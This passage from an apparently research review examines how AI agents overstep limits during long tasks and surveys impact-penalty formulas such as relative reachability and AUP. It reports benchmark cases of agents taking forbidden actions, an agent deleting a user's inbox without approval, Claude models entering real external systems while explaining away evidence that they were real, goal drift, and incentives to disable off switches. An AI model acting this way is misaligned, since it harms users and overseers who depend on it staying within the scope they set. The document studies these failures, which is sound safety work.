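The other benchmarks select even more directly for tasks that tempt agents to overstep. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if agents overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs, four by each of two models. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest overstepping rate of all the models they tested. Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test, and *SNARE* likewise presents its figure as an elicitation rate rather than an estimate of how common the behaviour is.

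A benchmark with a different mix of tasks could produce a very different rate of overstepping from the same agents. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 tasks three times in each configuration. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, about 47% of the combinations of task and configuration would include at least one failure in three runs. The actual figure was 24.3%, which suggests that agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks and seldom on the rest.

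These benchmarks can overstate how often agents overstep, but they can also understate it, because they mostly test for actions that the researchers thought of in advance. Measuring how common the problem is would require people to judge full trajectories from a sample of ordinary requests.

### One forbidden action or many small ones

None of these studies shows that overstepping grew gradually, because each benchmark counts a run as overstepping if it contains a single forbidden action. Deleting `.env.old`, for example, is an ordinary violation rather than drift. The number of traps an agent sets off doesn't measure gradual growth either, because one command can set off several. OpenHands set off three at once when it deleted the folder containing the protected file.

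The first benchmark by Qu and colleagues has a category called "scope creep", a name that suggests something close to incremental drift. In a repeat of the benchmark, the category's 25 scenarios produced no overeager runs in Claude Code, Gemini CLI or OpenHands, while 9.3% of runs in Codex CLI were overeager. Short tasks may give agents too little time to widen their work gradually. Runs in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI lasted at most five minutes. Zhang and colleagues set the same time limit, with a maximum of 35 turns, and acknowledge that their test could miss failures that emerge over days or repeated sessions.

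Cao and colleagues recorded when agents crossed a boundary. Collecting unnecessary data was most common between 20% and 50% of the way through a run, while widening the task or continuing past its proper end was most common between 60% and 80%. The timing partly reflects where the researchers had placed the temptations, though it would also fit agents treating the limit more loosely as a run goes on.

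*Beyond Automation* describes a session that is closer to a case of a limit widening step by step. The model suggested testing a network outside the authorised scope as one option, and the participant selected it. The model treated the selection as authorisation and began testing. It later identified the network as outside the original scope but continued because the participant had approved the earlier step.

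## What loosens a limit during a long task?

An agent can respect a limit for the first five rounds of a task and break it in the fifteenth, even though the instruction has not changed. Sometimes the agent has forgotten the limit, but in other cases it still applies the limit and interprets it more loosely, because its own earlier steps make the next one look normal. Repeating the instruction works well if the agent has forgotten it, but the effect can fade within a few turns if the agent has started to interpret it loosely.

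Nearly all the experiments on this use exact limits, since a program can check those. They show what can happen to a limit over a long task, but applying their results to a vague word like "small" takes some inference.

### Prohibitions in long conversations

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tests whether 12 models keep following eight formatting rules as a conversation grows. Each model investigates a fault in a web application, and on its second turn it reads a policy file containing the rules. Three are requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five are prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After a few specific requests, the user just tells the model to continue. Then, on turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asks for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checks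 it against all eight rules. The study doesn't test vague limits or the accumulation of steps, because the rules are exact and only one reply counts in each trial.

The study ran 4,416 trials but recorded results for each rule in only four models. The table shows the percentage of reports that followed a rule, out of about 30 for each model and length:

| Turn | Mistral Large 3: incident number | Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | Qwen 3.5: no bullet points | Nemotron 120B: no bullet points | Gemma 4: no bullet points |
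|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 73 | 60 | 77 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 53 | 37 | 43 | 100 |
| 13 | 100 | 37 | 30 | 43 | 100 |
| 16 | 100 | 33 | 27 | 60 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 27 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| 25 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 63 | 100 |

Mistral followed the ban on bullet points in 22 of 30 reports at turn 5 but only 6 of 30 at turn 25. It included the required incident number every time, so monitoring only the required items would have missed the problem.

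Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist is too broad for these results. Mistral obeyed a ban on the first person in at least 97% of reports at every length, and Gemma broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials. Qwen often failed to meet a requirement to end every reply with a fixed marker, doing so in only 23% to 47% of reports. The ban on bullet points may be a special case because models often use bullets in long incident reports.

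For the other eight models, the study recorded only whether a report broke at least one rule. The rate for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed between 10% and 30%. GPT-4o-mini broke a rule in every trial, even the shortest, so its rate couldn't rise in longer conversations.

Gamage attributes the decline to the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of the context), which spreads more thinly as the context grows, until the policy file no longer overrides the model's habits. Alternatively, requirements may last because the model copies its earlier replies. Each reply with an incident number is an example for the next, but a reply that obeys a ban on bullets contains nothing to copy. A bulleted list at turn 10 is still in the context at turn 16, so part of the decline could come from the model imitating its own violations.

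The amount of text seems to be only part of the cause, and its subject apparently mattered more. In a second version of the test, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, and models generally broke more rules. A third version, run on only two models, used neutral descriptions that were at least as long. These produced 38% of that increase in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama. The longest trials reached only about 35,000 tokens, which a coding agent can exceed by reading a few dozen files.

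"Keep it small" works more like a prohibition than a requirement, because an agent follows it by not making further edits. If prohibitions do lose their effect sooner than requirements, an agent told to do "a small clean-up" might keep cleaning up after it has stopped keeping the changes small, though Gamage's study doesn't test this.

### When a summary drops the limit

A long task eventually fills the context. Many harnesses then use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary so the agent can keep working. The summary usually records what the agent has done and what remains, but it can leave out what the agent must not do and still seem complete.

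In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a summary drops a limit. They gave five models ordinary tasks in a simulated workplace. In one, an agent prepares to restore an earlier version of a faulty program but must wait for the release owner's approval before making the change. The summary kept the goal and the version to restore, but dropped the requirement to wait. The agents always had a permitted way to finish, and nobody gave them malicious instructions.

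The first part of the study covered 1,200 trajectories in six areas of work. When the agent had a tool that could carry out the forbidden action and the limit was still in its context, it crossed the limit in 9% of runs. When the summary left out the limit, the agent crossed it in 55% of runs. Without such a tool, the agent could not cross the limit, so the rate was zero. Urgency had a smaller effect than losing the limit. When the limit was missing and the tool was available, a pressing deadline or similar demand raised the rate from 49% to 61%.

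In ten further areas of work, all with urgent tasks, agents that no longer had the limit crossed it in 62% of runs. The rate ranged from 30% to 92% across models. Across tasks, it ranged from 20% for granting someone a privileged role to 100% for the faulty program. With the limit restored, no agent crossed it in 250 runs of the same tasks.

Ying and colleagues then separated compaction from the loss of the limit. They compared three versions of the context in four areas of work, with 100 runs for each version:

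| What the agent could see | Runs that crossed the limit |
|---|---|
| The full history | 0% |
| A summary that kept the limit | 0% |
| A summary that dropped the limit | 87% |

So shortening the context did no harm in itself. The 87% is partly a result of the researchers choosing the four areas where agents had crossed the limit most often. More importantly, they removed the limit on purpose, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary compaction loses a limit. To the model, a prohibition missing from the summary is the same as one the user never stated, and agents often do more than the user wants when the scope is unstated.

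These limits were exact, and a single action was enough to break one. A vague limit is harder to preserve, because a summary can repeat the word "small" and still omit what the agent needs to apply it. Suppose the agent has changed ten files in the clean-up when the harness compacts the context. The summary reads, "The user wants a small clean-up. Tests pass. Some misleading names remain." The agent can now see the project's current state but not its starting point, much like a model that has to increase a share "slightly" and knows only its current value. It could reasonably decide that changing ten more files would be small. If this happens after each of five compactions, the agent changes 60 files in total, although it keeps to the user's limit in each stretch between compactions. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

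In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, reported that an agent called OpenClaw had begun deleting her inbox despite instructions to wait for approval. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) lists the incident among recent failures of agents in real use. The limit was exact, because Yue either had or had not approved a deletion, so the agent forgot or disregarded a rule rather than drifting past a vague one.

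### Earlier steps as a pattern to follow

An agent's own history can also make it less likely to follow a limit that is still in its context. Much of the evidence for this comes from research on goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the objective it was given. These studies test whether an agent's past actions change how it follows an instruction it can still see, though they don't test vague limits on amount.

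Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 manage the investments of a fictional fund. The agent had a permanent instruction either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter of trading. The researchers measured drift as how much less of its budget the agent put into suitable stocks under pressure than in a run without pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2.

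In some runs, news articles and emails from investors argued for the opposite goal. When the instruction only stated that the goal was profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agents to use the whole budget for their goal and completely ignore the other one reduced drift significantly in every model.

That wording was not enough when agents had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse agents were at returning. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64, when its context held over 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling the wrong stocks they already held than at avoiding new ones.

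A longer first phase could cause more drift for at least two reasons. The instruction is further back in the context, and the agent has seen more examples of itself pursuing profit. To test distance alone, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower on almost every measure, so distance explains little of the effect. This fits Gamage's finding that neutral text did less harm than text about cloud computing.

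The researchers then kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had written or done with random strings. The agent drifted more when the context contained more of these strings. They interpret this as pattern-matching, in which a model tends to continue whatever its context shows it doing. But an agent that copies random strings can't use its tools, so it automatically gets the maximum drift score, even though it has broken down rather than read the goal more loosely. Most correlations between this test and the original drift were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

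If pattern-matching does play a part, the agent doing the clean-up has many examples to follow. By round fifteen, its context contains fourteen rounds in which it found more untidy files and changed them, none in which it decided that it had done enough, and only one mention of the instruction to keep the work small.

### Taking over work that has already drifted

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the same kind of pressure, every newer model kept to its goal for 30 quarters with only minor fluctuations. GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

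The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini. Each spent ten more quarters continuing a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from maximising profit. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, which had shown no drift of their own, generally moved further from the goal. Versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but pursued it imperfectly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit. Every model continued the same run, so a different one might have changed the ranking.

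A harder version added a planned change of goal. GPT-4o-mini first spent 32 quarters cutting emissions, as instructed, and was then supposed to switch to profit. A newer model took over ten quarters after that. Only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift. Most of the others put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the low-emission ones they had inherited, so the portfolio as a whole was still wrong even though each new investment was correct. This is the study's closest case to a problem of totals, although the excess came from an earlier agent. In the clean-up, a new agent that took over at 45 files might stay well within "small" from then on and never consider restoring any of the 45.

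Models can also keep repeating their own earlier behavior. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters and then rewrote its original instruction to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also good at switching.

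How well a model follows its instructions in general does not predict how well it resists drift. When a user message directly contradicted the permanent instruction, Qwen3-235B followed the permanent instruction more often than any other model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, yet it was among the models most likely to inherit drift.

The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients first while messages and patient deaths pushed them to prioritize medical need instead. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for interpretation than managing a portfolio. However, they ran fewer emergency-room simulations, and some models may have resisted the instruction for other reasons. None of the models in the study is among the strongest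 as of December 2026.

### When the instruction leaves something open

Menon and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes received a drift score above zero even when their messages were in line with their goal. Based on the transcripts, the cause was probably the wording of the original instruction. It told the agent to use all of its quarterly budget for profit but didn't say whether this included money already invested in other stocks.

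The score shows why this matters. Let $A$ be the amount invested in stocks that fit the goal, $M$ the amount in stocks that don't, and $T$ the total budget, including earlier investments. The score in a given quarter is

$$G = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{A - M}{T}.$$

Suppose an agent takes over a fund of 100, with 40 already in low-emission stocks that an earlier agent bought. It keeps those stocks and puts all of the 60 it has available into profitable stocks. Then $A = 60$, $M = 40$ and $G = 0.4$. This agent could fairly claim to have followed the original instruction.

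The researchers therefore compared the original wording with a version that explicitly included current holdings, again in runs where each model took over from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5-mini improved the most. It struggled to follow the goal fully under the original wording but followed it consistently under the explicit one. The change made little or no difference for most other models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse, so clearer wording didn't reliably prevent inherited drift.

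"Your quarterly budget" is ambiguous rather than vague, but the result still suggests how a loose reading can arise. Menon and colleagues suggest that the agent either was unsure what the user meant or chose the reading that suited its existing preferences. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

### Evidence judged in the middle of a task

Anthropic found something closer to that second explanation when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify continuing. None of the prompts said which systems the model could touch, so the scope was unstated rather than vague. The runs lasted about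 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic showed each result from the run to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the history. These copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly said so about only 1%.

This comparison exaggerates the bias, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model could ignore the matter and did so about 27% of the time. A fairer comparison comes from another incident, in which an unreleased research model spent part of its run trying to work out whether the internet it had reached was real. It read 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while a copy without the history read 66% of it that way. The gap is smaller, but the same model still reached different conclusions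 from the same evidence depending on what it was in the middle of doing.

Anthropic also stopped the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to a harmful plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. After 250 of the run's roughly 1,880 actions, only about 15% did. The evidence had not weakened, so the model seems to have lowered its estimate of the harm as the run continued.

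Compaction affected these answers unpredictably. The share that acknowledged possible harm fell to almost zero after the first summary, then rose to about 40% after the second. Apparently, a summary can lose a limit, but it can also pass on a biased reading or interrupt it.

Judging each step in isolation fails in the clean-up. In the Mythos 5 incident, however, judging each piece of evidence in isolation gave a more accurate answer, because a copy without the history was not already committed to the idea of a simulation. A reviewer who sees only the latest step may therefore correct an agent's biased reading but still miss a growing total. Showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning brings the bias back. Anthropic tested monitors that read the model's reasoning, and they would have missed the incident because it led them to the same conclusion, that nothing was real.

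### How quickly a reminder wears off

To find out whether Mythos 5 continued mainly because it had already started, Anthropic replayed the run from points near its harmful actions. In some replays, a message from the user reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The result depended on how many turns the model took between the reminder and the action:

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
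|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was exact and still in the context, and three turns is far too short for the kind of fading that Gamage measured. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. The pattern is the best evidence here that an agent's recent activity can weaken a limit it can still see. But Anthropic inserted the reminder into runs that were already going badly, so the result may show how hard it is to stop such a run rather than how fast a limit weakens in an ordinary one.

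The unreleased model also became less likely to stop later in its run. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the test had broken down. When replayed from the point where it first lost contact with its assigned target, the model ended the task within four turns every time. When replayed from a later point, after it had considered whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time. The two points differ in more than the length of the run, but the model had good reason to stop at both.

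The unreleased model eventually recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, about half of the runs would still be going after 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, some runs might never stop.

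Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action in roughly 80% of simulated versions of these incidents, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to break into anything.

### Doubts about permission

In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 worked on its assigned target for about 1,800 actions without success, then found a company with nearly the same name. It knew that it had reached a real company but assumed that this was part of the exercise too. In replays, the model's reasoning raised the question of who owned the system or had authorised access in only 1.5% of cases.

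Anthropic replayed the moment of discovery with different evidence. With the original evidence, the model interacted with the company's system in about 69% of replays. Adding proof that the company was real barely changed this (67%), as expected, since the model already believed it was. A notice on the system that access was not permitted lowered the figure to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. An explicit prohibition from the user reduced the figure to zero.

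The model therefore responded to a limit when somebody stated one, but it didn't look for one itself. Specific questions had a similar effect. When asked whether it had permission, Opus 4.7 said yes in 75% of cases. When the researchers then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not cover one. A user could ask an equally specific question about a vague limit, such as how many files the agent has changed since the start and why that still counts as small.

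Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a data access restriction. The report groups these cases into four categories by what Claude did, and the categories don't show whether a limit loosened gradually.

A user can also deliberately weaken a limit. Benchmarks such as the one by Bisconti and colleagues test this with requests that go from harmless to risky over several turns.

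### Testing a vague limit for loosening

Anthropic's method of stopping a run to ask a question could show whether an agent reads "small" more loosely as a clean-up goes on. Researchers could save the agent's context after rounds 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and each time ask a copy of the model how many files in total a small clean-up of this project may change. Suppose the agent has changed 30 files by round 10. If the answer has risen from ten in round 1 to 40, the model is reading the word more loosely as the total grows. If the answer is still ten and the agent carries on, the limit no longer affects what it does. The question goes to a copy because it could act as a reminder in the real run.

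No published study appears to have done this. The table lists the conditions that existing studies link to weaker limits:

| Condition | Evidence | Was the limit vague? |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation is long | Gamage: Mistral's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 20%, while Gemma barely changed | No, exact formatting rules |
| A summary drops the limit | Ying and colleagues: 87% of runs crossed the limit, compared with none when the summary kept it | No, exact prohibitions |
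| The agent's earlier steps set a different pattern | Arike and colleagues: agents drifted more after longer phases with another goal, with suggestive evidence of pattern-matching | No, a clear goal |
| The agent takes over work that has drifted | Menon and colleagues: several models that resisted pressure continued another model's drift, though less so in the emergency room | No, a clear goal |
| The instruction leaves something open | Menon and colleagues: clearer wording removed the drift in GPT-5-mini and made little difference to most others | Ambiguous, but not vague |
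| The agent has committed to a course of action | Anthropic: a model read 31% of evidence as real during a task, and a copy without the history read 66% that way | No, the scope was unstated |
| The agent has taken several turns since a reminder | Anthropic: the share of replays that stopped fell from 90% to 40% within three turns | No, an exact scope |
| Nobody has questioned the agent's permission | Anthropic: Opus 4.7 interacted with a real company's system in 69% of replays, 23% after a notice and none after a prohibition | No, the scope was unstated |

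## Can "small impact" be defined exactly?

An agent can reinterpret a word like "small" halfway through a task, which is one reason to replace the word with a formula. Since at least 2017, researchers have tried to turn "have little effect" into a penalty that lowers an agent's score as its effect on the world grows. They tested these penalties mostly on reinforcement-learning agents in simple simulations, not on language models. Even in those simulations, an exactly defined penalty can miss a large total effect, depending on what it compares each step with.

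### A penalty for changing the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were concerned with very powerful AI, which might filter a user's spam by shutting down the internet. Nobody could list everything such an AI must not do, so they proposed to give it the objective

$$U = u - \mu R.$$

Here $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ is the penalty for impact and $\mu$ is the weight of that penalty. The value of $u$ has an upper bound, so that even extreme success can't outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact.

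To calculate $R$, they compare a forecast of the world in which the AI is switched on ($X$) with one in which it never is ($\neg X$). A long list of values, $V$, describes each possible world. It covers millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

$$R = \max_V \left| P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X) \right|,$$

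the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any list. If the AI raises the probability of one list from 10% to 15% and changes no other by more, $R$ is 0.05. An AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of the variables.

$R$ depends on how finely someone divides up the variables. Suppose the only variable is a thermostat setting, the AI moves it from 20°C to 26°C, and the forecasts are certain. If the list records only that the setting is in the twenties, $R$ stays at zero. If it records half degrees, $R$ reaches its maximum of 1 at the first half degree and can't rise further.

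### Measuring lost options

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures impact by the options an action removes. At every step, the agent receives its task reward minus $\beta$ times its deviation from a baseline state. The weight $\beta$ plays the same role as $\mu$.

They first define how easily an agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

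$$\mathrm{reach}(x, y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x, y)}\right].$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, $N_\pi(x, y)$ is the number of steps it takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance events. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and makes distant states count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state two steps away scores about 0.98, and one that the agent can never reach scores 0. Relative reachability is then

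$$\mathrm{RR}(s_t, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\mathrm{reach}(s'_t, s) - \mathrm{reach}(s_t, s),\ 0\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ the baseline, $S$ the set of all possible states and $|S|$ their number. The formula averages how much harder each state has become to reach and ignores any that have become easier.

A room with two vases, each intact or broken, has four possible states. The agent can reach all four while both vases are intact. With $\gamma = 1$, breaking one vase leaves two states within reach, for a penalty of 2/4, and breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 3/4. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it gave the maximum penalty for one broken vase or a hundred.

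Moving a thermostat incurs no penalty under this measure when $\gamma = 1$, because the agent can always move it back. The same is true of edits to files with a saved copy, so a reversible clean-up could grow to any size without being penalized.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and penalises changes in how well it could pursue them:

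$$\mathrm{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \right|.$$

$Q_i(s, a)$ is the highest score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and pursued that goal from then on, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises

$$R - \lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{Penalty}}{\mathrm{Scale}},$$

where $R$ is now the task reward for the action, $\lambda$ is the weight and $\mathrm{Scale}$ is usually the sum of the scores $Q_i(s, \varnothing)$. Suppose doing nothing would leave the agent able to score 10 on each of two goals, and an action changes these to 6 and 11. The penalty is 4 + 1 = 5 and the scale is 20, so with $\lambda = 0.67$ the action costs about 0.17.

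The penalty counts gains in what the agent can achieve as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch can achieve more afterwards. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

### One thermostat and three baselines

Suppose an agent raises a thermostat from 20°C to 26°C in twelve half-degree steps. For simplicity, the penalty is one point per degree of deviation, with the first degree at each step exempt. This exemption isn't in the formulas above. It represents a check on each step that lets small changes through.

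The baseline can be the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted (the inaction baseline), or the state if the agent had skipped only this step (the stepwise inaction baseline). In the notation used for the clean-up, if nothing else is changing, comparing with the starting state measures the total $D_t$ and comparing with a skipped step measures the step $d_t$.

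| Baseline | Deviation, first move to last | Points charged, no allowance | Points charged, one degree free per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.5 to 6 | 39 | 27.5 |
| Agent never acted | 0.5 to 6 | 39 | 27.5 |
| Agent skipped only this step | 0.5 each time | 6 | 0 |

The first two baselines give 39 points because they penalize the whole deviation again at every step, starting at 0.5 points and rising by 0.5 each time to 6. With the allowance, the penalty is zero for the first two moves, half a point at the third and five points at the twelfth. Under the stepwise baseline, each new setting becomes the normal one for the next comparison, so the deviation never exceeds half a degree and always falls within the allowance.

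Comparing with the starting state also penalises the agent for changes it didn't make. If a resident raises the same thermostat by two degrees during the run, it ends at 28°C. The starting-state comparison measures a change of eight degrees, but the inaction baseline measures six, because the setting would have been 22°C without the agent. An agent penalised for all eight would have a reason to stop the resident from changing the setting, behaviour that Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

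### Adding up the charges

The agent avoids a penalty for the six-degree change only when the stepwise baseline is combined with the free allowance. Without the allowance, it loses half a point on each of the twelve steps, the same total as for a single six-degree move. Splitting a change into smaller steps can't reduce the sum of the distances, because the steps always add up to at least the overall change. But splitting can get around a threshold applied to each step. With one degree free per step, the agent could move the thermostat twelve degrees in twelve steps without any penalty.

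Even a summed penalty discourages change without limiting it. If each half degree earns the agent 0.6 points and loses it 0.5, the twelfth move is as worthwhile as the first, and the agent accepts the full penalty for going to 26°C. A penalty that grows faster than the total change can stop the agent earlier. Suppose the penalty for each move is the increase it causes in the square of the distance from 20°C. The first half degree then loses the agent 0.25 points and the second 0.75, so the agent stops after one move. This works only if the formula keeps measuring from the starting point. The alternative is a fixed cap enforced by the harness.

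A formula can also miss the total impact when several agents share the work. If twelve agents each move the thermostat half a degree, and the formula compares each one with a world in which that agent alone never acted, every deviation is half a degree. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise this risk and also suggest using the effect deliberately. In their example, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, and each supplies one coordinate, assuming the other is switched off. Under that assumption the laser will miss, so each answer counts as low impact, but together they deflect the asteroid. To prevent unwanted accumulation, they propose making each AI indifferent to the others' existence and outputs, which they call a patch rather than a general solution.

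### Undoing useful work

The inaction baseline measures the total correctly in the thermostat example, but it can reward an agent for reversing its own useful work. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a vase on a conveyor belt, which will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it. The agent gets a reward for removing the vase. But the vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the penalty continues for as long as the vase survives. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. Similarly, an agent that gets a single reward when the thermostat reaches 26°C could collect it and then return the setting to 20°C.

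Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. It penalizes the agent for each change once, when the agent makes it, so undoing the change later does not reduce the penalty.

However, the agent then has no reason to undo a change that went too far. Moving the thermostat back from 26°C to 20°C in half-degree steps adds another six points to the penalty, for a total of twelve, even though the thermostat ends where it started. An agent that noticed it had changed 60 files in "a small clean-up" would likewise be penalized again for restoring 50 of them.

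Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that none of these baselines separates harmful offsetting from useful offsetting. They discuss a proposal to allow all offsetting but keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. The agent would then leave the vase off the belt. They object that many tasks, such as a clean-up, have no distinct point of completion, and that the continuing reward gives the agent a reason to resist being shut down. The reward could also lead the agent to ignore side effects that occur after the task is done.

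Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing for one step could cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent judged against that crash would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

### Effects that arrive later

A stepwise comparison can also miss delayed effects. If the formula measures room temperature rather than the thermostat setting, the room is equally warm right after a move and right after a skipped move, because the heating hasn't caught up. Once it has, the extra warmth is already part of the baseline. All twelve moves could then incur no penalty, even without an allowance.

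The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing further, once with its latest action and once without it. The agent is then penalized for the coming warmth when it moves the thermostat. Turner and colleagues show how much this can matter with an agent whose only auxiliary goal is to stay on, and which will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. With the discount factor from their experiments, 0.996, the agent can expect a score of 250 on this goal if it disables the switch now and 249 if it waits, because it could still disable the switch at the next step. Without a rollout, the penalty for disabling the switch now is the difference of 1, but a rollout assumes that the agent would otherwise keep doing nothing and shut down, which raises the penalty to 250.

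Rollouts need a model that predicts the world accurately, and they don't restore the incentive to repair. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that will knock over a vase. The rollout penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door would save the vase but wouldn't reduce the penalty.

### What the gridworlds showed

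The early experiments used gridworlds, small simulations in which an agent moves from square to square. Turner and colleagues used five, four of them from earlier papers. Each had one possible side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet that was about to reach a person. In the last case, the agent was supposed to leave the pallet alone. The agent passed if it achieved the best available outcome.

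| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, learned without a model or rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
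| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The results match the arguments about baselines. The agent interfered with the pallet when the baseline was the starting state, and it put the vase back when the baseline was inaction. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. Krakovna and colleagues found in a later version of their paper that relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided both interference and offsetting.

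We can learn little from these tests about how side effects accumulate. Each side effect was a single event, and Turner and colleagues ended every episode within 20 steps. The agents with rollouts also had a perfect model of their world. For each case, Krakovna and colleagues chose the best of eight values of $\beta$ using a performance score that a user with a real project would not have. The score recorded whether the agent had behaved as the designers wanted, and it was hidden from the agent.

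### Have language-model agents used these measures?

Little published work applies these measures to language-model agents. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of possible states, which is impractical for anything much more complex than a gridworld. Even a rollout for an agent that sends emails would require predicting how the recipients will respond.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to a language-model agent. They penalise the agent's proposed actions for differing from a cautious alternative at the same step, and adjust $\lambda$ according to the losses they observe. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a theoretical paper, uses an extension of AUP to make low impact one of five separate objectives. Neither paper tests whether a penalty keeps a total within a vague limit.

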